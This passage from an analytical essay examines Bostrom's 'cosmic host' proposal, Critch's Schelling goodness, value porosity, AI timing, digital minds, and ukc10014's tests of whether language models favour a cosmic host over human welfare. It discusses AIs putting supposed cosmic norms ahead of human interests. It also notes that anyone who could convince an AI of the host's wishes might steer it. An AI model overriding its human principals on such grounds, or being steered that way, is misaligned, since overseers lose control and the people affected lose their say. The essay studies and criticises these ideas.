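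Any one of several alternatives would be enough for a host to exist, but the case for norms that should guide us depends on all five assumptions being true. Someone who gave each assumption a 70% chance, given the earlier ones, would give all five together about a 17% chance. That might satisfy Bostrom, who asks only for a small chance, but it would not justify large sacrifices.

On rationality, ukc10014 cites the astronomer Charles Lineweaver, who argues that evolution does not tend to produce human-like intelligence. Dolphins and octopuses have no radio telescopes and, on his view, don't need them. Aliens might be well adapted to their worlds and still have no concepts we would recognize as moral. This objection is most serious for evidential cooperation, which needs agents that reason alike, and less serious for a host of simulators, who would at least have to be good at building computers.

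Many advanced civilizations might also not want to influence anyone. They could merge into their environments, as the novelist Stanisław Lem imagined, or hide for fear of attack. They could sleep for billions of years until a colder universe makes computing more efficient, then wake up and disagree with whatever the others had settled in the meantime. But Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg have argued that a splinter group can launch its own expansion even when most of its civilization opposes it.

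Bostrom defines the host as those whose preferences dominate, so quiet civilizations do not refute him, but they do make the host less representative. If only the most meddlesome civilizations take part, it is harder to see why their agreement should bind anyone morally, though ignoring it may still be dangerous.

Distance would also make negotiation very slow, since messages take years between stars and millions of years between galaxies. A civilization might be able to check its neighbour's promises only at their common border. ukc10014 sets simulations and the multiverse aside here, and admits that the omission matters. A simulator has no such delays in dealing with the people it simulates, but it could presumably also impose any rule on them with almost no effort, which the essay calls domination. Of the possible hosts, a simulator could therefore make its wishes felt most easily, but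 those wishes also look least like norms.

Bostrom concedes much of this in the 2024 paper. He describes a spectrum of hosts, from members "acting at cross-purposes" to a fully unified one, and allows that cosmic norms might reflect preferences weighted by power or resources. He thinks even a divided host might favour a common norm, as two countries at war might both wish for an arbitrator strong enough to stop them. But countries can share that wish and keep fighting, so Bostrom adds that the norm would need strong enough backing to establish peace. He doesn't estimate how likely that is.

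### Schelling goodness

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, found a way to ask what civilizations would agree on without assuming that any of them have agreed. In *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (2026), he starts with two people who have arranged to meet in Paris the next day but haven't set a place or time, and their phones have stopped working. Both will probably go to the Eiffel Tower at noon, because each expects the other to. An answer that people choose because they expect others to choose it is called a Schelling point, after the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied such games.

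Critch turns moral questions into games of this kind. A population's Schelling answer to a question is the answer its members would most commonly give if someone asked them separately and they all knew that everyone was trying to give the most common answer. For the cosmic version, the population includes every plausible kind of intelligent civilization. The answers cover only what is good or bad other things being equal, so "lying is bad" means that a lie counts against a plan but does not always rule it out.

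Critch's main example is stealing, which he defines roughly as taking an agent's resources without permission, in a way that upsets stable expectations about who controls what. A civilization has reason to discourage stealing because plans need resources to stay where people expect them, and it is hard to imagine one that flourishes while openly teaching that stealing is good. Anyone can notice this imbalance and expect others to notice it, so "bad" becomes the obvious answer to whether stealing is good or bad. Critch thinks even a civilization that robs outsiders could recognize this, whether or not it stops robbing them.

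This supports some of Bostrom's guesses better than Bostrom does, because it gives a reason why very different societies would arrive at each norm. Critch reaches "mutually beneficial trade is good" in the same way. He has no comparable argument for compliance, and he thinks the cosmic answer would be that it is wrong for a civilization to force its values on another.

One weakness of the method is that the answer depends on who is playing. A commenter who had been a Parisian for most of their life first thought of the square in front of Notre-Dame. Critch also admits that simple arguments can mislead. Suppose 10% of the population favours "good" for a simple reason, 20% favours "bad" for a simple reason, and 70% favours "good" for a reason too complex for humans to follow. Humans might then wrongly guess "bad".

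In another comment, Wei Dai objected that he "kills" and "steals from" his AI coding agents all the time, by shutting them down and reclaiming their resources. A civilization of countless agents aligned to one central superintelligence might do the same and think stealing is good, or never consider it a moral issue. Whether stealing is wrong may seem important to humans only because they have conflicting values and cannot make copies of themselves that share their goals.

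Critch replied that he chose stealing because of his work on a mathematical account of agents and their boundaries, not because humans worry about it. He had noticed that wherever agents persist, there are tendencies to respect those boundaries. He added that the agreement to seek a common answer is part of the thought experiment, not a claim about real civilizations. This answers the charge that he assumes every civilization would take part, but it does less to show that Dai's civilization would have any use for the result. If its members are more like cells in one body than like neighbours, that civilization could agree that stealing is bad and still find that almost nothing its members do to one another counts as stealing.

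Critch does not claim that real civilizations follow these norms, which can exist with hardly any adherents. They therefore lack the authority over us that Bostrom's senior manager has over the junior one. Critch's reason for caring about them is mostly practical: a civilization that respects simple, widely recognizable norms will look like a better partner to any others it meets.

Another commenter suggested that the cosmic answer might approve of exploiting sentient beings who have no power. Critch guessed that it would not, though he was less sure of this than of the answer about stealing. He thought sentient beings would generally want a kind of cosmic insurance in case they became powerless themselves. This gives the powerful a reason for mercy as long as they can imagine losing their position, but a host certain that nothing could ever threaten it would not need the insurance.

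## What cosmic norms would mean for AI and digital minds

Bostrom mentions the idea of a good cosmic citizen in only one sentence of the 2022 draft, but he develops it in the second half of the 2024 paper. There he compares a civilization that builds superintelligence to parents raising a child. Parents want their child to do well, but they also have moral and prudential reasons to raise it to respect the norms of its community. He thinks caring only about humans and other earthly creatures may resemble the selfishness of a person who pursues only her own interests.

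A good cosmic citizen could still have its own aims, and cosmic norms may let it spend part of its resources as it likes. But it would not decide how much influence it has over the norms. Votes might be allocated by person, by civilization, by unit of free energy or by computing operation, and older civilizations might get more of them. Bostrom says humans should not insist on the scheme that seems fairest to them if the cosmic order uses a different one. If members of the cosmic host are fighting, a good citizen might act like a neutral country that sends aid and proposes a settlement, although he warns that clumsy meddling can do harm.

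He also thinks a newcomer's attitude matters. He suggests that approaching the host with a plan to maximize one's own gains might be wrong in itself, and that "game theory may be morally suspect." This is awkward because his account of how distant civilizations could cooperate depends partly on their modelling one another's choices.

### Reasons to respect the host's norms

The prudential reason is that the host may treat us, or things we care about, according to how we act. Bostrom also gives three possible moral grounds. The first, which he calls constitutive, is that cosmic norms, or an idealized version of them, may be part of what makes moral claims true. He cites the 2022 draft for this ground, the only one that relies on the draft's metaethics, so someone who denies that morality consists of idealized praise and blame can still accept the other two.

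The derivative ground rests on ordinary moral reasons for deference and cooperation. If everyone else in a sleeping compartment wants the window open, a passenger may have moral reason to leave it open, even if she is strong enough to shut it. A guest may have reason to follow house rules that seem odd to her, and a new immigrant may have reason to obey a mildly harmful law that she could break undetected. In each case, compliance requires little sacrifice, and the other people have an obvious claim because they share the compartment, own the house or already live in the country. A civilization in another galaxy has a less clear claim on how we use ours. A guest also need not help her host beat his dog, so the examples support only limited deference.

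The epistemic ground is for people who think moral facts do not depend on anyone's attitudes. Bostrom asks why our species, with its peculiar evolution and troubled history, would be better at finding such facts than the typical member of the host, which surpasses us in almost every other field of knowledge. This extends the principle of epistemic deference from *Superintelligence* to minds we cannot consult. He argues that imagining another point of view can still help, as when someone in a dispute asks how a disinterested observer would see it. We could also keep resources in reserve until we hear from the host or come closer to knowing what it knows.

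Bostrom sees a danger in leaving everything to a wiser future humanity. People who don't yet know whether they will be strong or weak have selfish reasons to favour fair rules, but the strong may lose those reasons once they learn their position. Our descendants might likewise know more about cosmic norms but have less motive to follow them. The cosmic host might therefore care whether we now steer toward a future in which those norms are followed.

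These grounds would call for different kinds of AI. If cosmic norms constitute morality, the AI should treat them as its standard. If we merely owe the host some consideration, the AI should weigh the host's wishes against other duties. If the host is only a better judge, the AI should treat its opinion as evidence, which other evidence could outweigh. An AI with only the prudential reason would comply only as long as doing so served its interests. Bostrom uses "respect" for all of these, but the differences would matter a great deal if the host wanted something terrible.

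### How the aim differs from CEV

Building a good cosmic citizen would be a form of indirect normativity, because the designers would leave the AI to find out what the norms are. An AI following CEV would estimate what humanity would want after idealized reflection. A good cosmic citizen would instead estimate the actual views of the host's members, who are distant but may already have done that kind of reflection.

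A superintelligence could be asked to work out what humans want or what the cosmic host wants, but it would have much better evidence about humans. It could interview them and read what they have written, whereas it might have to infer the host's wishes from a theory of which civilizations are likely to exist. *What can we say about the cosmic host* adds that pure reasoning and simulations may not reveal whether there is a host, and that the AI may need evidence from a search for alien signals. Humans would also find the AI's conclusions about the host harder to check. If it reported a human wish, they could at least ask whether they might come to want that.

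The two aims differ most when the AI's conclusions go against human interests. CEV may overrule what people want today, but only in favour of what they would want on reflection. Being a good cosmic citizen is closer to Bostrom's older goal of moral rightness, which could require everyone's death. In the 2024 paper, Bostrom says that a superintelligence fully aligned with the host would shut itself down if it concluded that the host preferred it not to exist. Shutting down limits the damage to the host. He describes no similar safeguard for humans, though cosmic norms might leave us some resources for our own purposes.

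In the 2022 draft, Bostrom hopes that the AI will also look after us, and says that "a little might go a long way". This is probably because, as he says in the later paper, human wants are fairly easy to satisfy. Most of us would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred. An AI that controlled billions of galaxies could therefore treat us very well using a tiny fraction of them. But a slight concern for humans protects them only if the cosmic norms permit the AI to act on it, or if the AI may put it ahead of those norms. Bostrom doesn't say which should take priority when they conflict.

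### An earlier version, for human benefit

Before the 2024 paper, Bostrom (2014), in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, had proposed an AI that would follow the lead of other AIs elsewhere in the multiverse. He meant it as a fallback in case nobody could work out how to implement coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) in time. In one version, our AI imagines an alien superintelligence receiving a message that asks what program it would like our AI to run. Our AI then runs whatever program it thinks the alien would send.

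In another version, the AI trades with distant alien AIs without contacting them. The designers give it a "porous" value, such as a wish that each alien AI make a "cookie", a small data file that takes almost no resources to produce. Alien AIs that predict this wish can make the file, and in return our AI does some of what they want here. Leaving out a negligible term, Bostrom writes the AI's utility as U = U₁(1 + γU₂), where U₁ measures success at its main goal, U₂ is the fraction of alien AIs that make the cookie, and γ sets how much the cookies matter.

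Suppose that, by mistake, the AI's main goal is to make paperclips. It controls 100 billion galaxies, and γ is 0.1. If trade raises U₂ from 0 to 0.01, utility rises by a factor of 1.001, so the AI would give up as many as one galaxy in a thousand, or 100 million. (Bostrom gives a billion, apparently by mistake.) He then supposes that the aliens capture 1% of this surplus, that 1% of the aliens have any human-friendly values, and that those values have 1% of the influence among those aliens. Humans would still get about a hundred galaxies, or a thousand by his figures.

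In 2014, Bostrom wanted to use alien AIs to rescue human interests, through a mechanism much like the one that might give a cosmic host influence here. He discussed filters for picking out the AIs most likely to be friendly to us. By 2024 his purpose was nearly the opposite, and he was warning against choosing the rules of cosmic influence to suit ourselves. He had mentioned in passing in the earlier paper that giving other AIs some influence "might be a nice thing to do for its own sake", and this idea has since become a large part of his case.

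### Would the host want us to hurry?

Cosmic norms probably have little effect on Earth at present, because humans don't know what they are, often lack the motivation to follow them, and can do almost nothing beyond the surface of one planet. Bostrom argues that a superintelligence could remove all these obstacles, so a host that cares about our region may want us to build one. Even a moderately cooperative superintelligence could be a useful trading partner for the host, though a quarrelsome one might be worse than none.

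He then asks whether the host would mind a delay. A century is negligible on an astronomical scale, but a host that cares about living people might care about the roughly 60 million who die each year. It might also care about digital minds, whose number and sophistication may be doubling about once a year. If that growth continued through a one-year pause in AI capabilities, the pause would contain as many years of digital life as all the time before it. Bostrom doesn't say whether this would be good or bad for the digital minds, and he tentatively treats such effects as unimportant to the host.

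Bostrom is more concerned that a delay could become permanent. Natural disasters are unlikely to end civilization in the next few centuries, but human-made risks may be significant within years or decades. Besides extinction, he worries about permanent stagnation. A regime with AI censors and reliable lie detectors might suppress dissent forever, and people might not recognize the decisive moment until long afterwards.

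The risk that a delay becomes permanent depends on how the delay comes about. Bostrom compares two six-month pauses. In one, a developer with a year's lead stops to check its safety mechanisms and must resume before long because competitors will catch up. In the other, campaigners persuade world leaders to ban anyone from running advanced AI models. He thinks the ban is more likely to last, because public hostility may harden and the enforcing agencies may gain power. He accepts that racing could destroy the world and with it the chance of superintelligence, but he finds it plausible that most delays would raise the risk of never developing it.

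Bostrom is much less sure how timing would affect the AI's character. More time might help researchers solve alignment, but computing power might also accumulate in the meantime, making progress more explosive when it resumed. He also doesn't know whether the host would prefer an AI aligned with humans. Since human wants are easy to satisfy, such an AI might leave plenty for others, while misaligned AIs might want every resource they could reach. If misaligned AIs had many competing goals of this kind, the host would probably want us to solve alignment, but if nearly all of them shared one goal and most of the host consisted of such AIs, it might prefer us to fail.

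In this last possibility, the host's interests could diverge far from ours, because it might lose little if humans died and a cooperative superintelligence survived them. The host's dislike of delay is therefore a weak reason for us to hurry, unless we also have reason to do what the host wants even when that harms us. Bostrom says at the end of the paper that he has not tried to cover every factor relevant to an overall assessment.

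Bostrom's next paper on the subject, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), leaves out the cosmic host and considers only the interests of people now alive. He sets aside aliens, simulations and digital minds with moral status as "arcane", though he still considers them important. In his simplest model, people can expect to live another 40 years without superintelligence, and 1,400 with it if it doesn't kill everyone. If x is the chance that it does, launching at once raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which means when x is below about 97%. With more elaborate models, he often favours moving quickly to the point where superintelligence is possible and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

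Bostrom again worries that a moratorium could become a permanent ban, so this concern does not depend on a cosmic host. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

### Digital minds among the makers of norms

Bostrom mentions digital minds once in the 2022 draft, in the ninth of his questions for future research. He asks whether his remarks on ethics connect with the theory of consciousness, especially with morally relevant experience in digital minds. He does not answer the question, so any view about how such minds should be treated has to come from his other notes.

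In note 19, Bostrom lists AI systems, along with institutions and networks, among the actors that can help shape moral norms, and says they need not be sentient to do so. He also sees a point in praising or blaming any kind of entity if this might change its behaviour or that of others. An AI could therefore judge others and be blamed itself, even if nothing that happens to it matters for its own sake.

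Bostrom's explanation of why suffering counts might also apply to some AI systems. He describes the human self with a machine-learning term, "mesaoptimizer", which means roughly a trained system that pursues goals of its own. An AI shaped by rewards and penalties might come to give them weight, and if it consciously felt them and had influence, it might push society's norms to accommodate its needs. But developers could presumably train it never to complain, and then it would put no pressure on the norms, however much it suffered.

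Digital minds without influence would, like Marta's traveller, depend on a community's general principles or its compassion. Bostrom guesses that we should not harm things the host cares about, and these may well include digital minds if the host consists largely of superintelligences. *What can we say about the cosmic host* suggests that cosmic norms might forbid making an AI suffer. Such norms would protect digital minds from us only if we believed in them and followed them.

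Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, address the subject more directly by outlining how humans might share a society with digital minds. They allow that some of these minds may have moral or political status because they are sentient or sapient, or on some other basis. The minds' moral claims would then depend on their own characteristics, whereas in the 2022 draft everything depends on which norms a community would uphold. Bostrom and Shulman also warn that current human norms will not always suit minds so different from ours. *Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"* objects that their list is still too conservative and anthropomorphic, as if they were adapting the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to a world that its concepts don't fit. A reply under the post, apparently by Bostrom or Shulman, describes the list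 as the working outline of an abandoned book project.

Humans could also end up as the weak party. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) discusses digital minds with superhumanly strong claims to resources and influence, partly because people could mass-produce them. If the 2022 draft is right, enough influence would also let such minds change the norms that determine what is right. A cosmic rule of one vote per computing operation would leave humans with almost none of the votes. In his last note, Bostrom hopes that a modest amount of concern will be enough for "all lesser beings", a group that may then include humans.

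### An experiment with language models

In 2026, ukc10014 tested whether existing language models would side with a cosmic host. The test used "constitutions", documents that set out how an AI should behave. ukc10014 started with 37 clauses modelled on an early constitution for Anthropic's Claude, had six simulated philosophical delegates amend each clause, and combined the results into two constitutions, one for an AI that gives the host a 10% chance of existing and one for an AI that gives it 90%. Language models also wrote 30 scenarios drawn from science fiction, fantasy and indigenous myth. In each scenario, the model under test had to choose whether to put human welfare, the reduction of suffering or the host's wishes first.

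Google's Gemini 3 Pro chose the host in 18% of its answers with no constitution and in 35% with the 90% document in its prompt. Claude Opus 4.6 rose by only 3 points, from 7%. Most tests consisted of three runs through the scenarios, or 90 answers, so Gemini's rise amounts to about fifteen answers. Claude's amounts to about three and could easily be noise.

Gemini's shift is larger, but that doesn't necessarily mean the model reasoned about a host. A different document, which left out aliens and simulations and called for policies that many kinds of agent could share, raised Gemini's score by 25 points. That document also dropped an instruction to prioritize preventing severe suffering, which may explain part of the difference. In one scenario, where a machine important to cosmic cooperation ran on the suffering of trillions of simulated beings, the 90% document moved several models away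 from the host.

The models may also have been matching their answers to the tone of the prompt. ukc10014 acknowledges this possibility and the circularity of testing language models on stories and constitutions that other language models wrote. Training a model on such a document might have effects that prompting it doesn't. Google retired the tested version of Gemini in March 2026, and its successor shifted by 12 points under the 90% document instead of 17. Newer models have replaced the others too, so the figures are weak evidence of how current systems would behave.

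### A flight from politics?

ukc10014 also had models debate the proposal. In one transcript, two copies of Claude Opus 4.1 discussed it, one of them under instructions to be slightly more sympathetic. The sympathetic copy had largely given in by about the twenty-fourth turn. The outcome may only reflect the model's training, but the transcript contains an objection that deserves an answer whoever makes it: deferring to a cosmic host is a flight from politics.

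People disagree about whose welfare an AI should serve, who should control it and how much risk to take in building it. If an AI settled such questions by citing cosmic norms, a political choice would look like a discovery, even though the AI's developers had influenced the result by deciding which possible hosts it should take seriously and how to combine those hosts' wishes. A more practical worry, from a Gemini transcript, is that anyone who could convince the AI that the host wanted something might be able to control it.

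CEV has a milder form of this problem, because its designers must decide whose wishes to include and how much agreement to require. But the answer is at least drawn from the wishes of the people affected, who can protest if it seems to misrepresent them. No member of the host is available to do that. Bostrom's rule that humans should not fix their own share of cosmic influence doesn't help, since someone on Earth still has to guess what share the host would allow. The objection is much stronger against a company that builds deference to the host into its AI on its own authority than against a public that chooses to do so after open debate.
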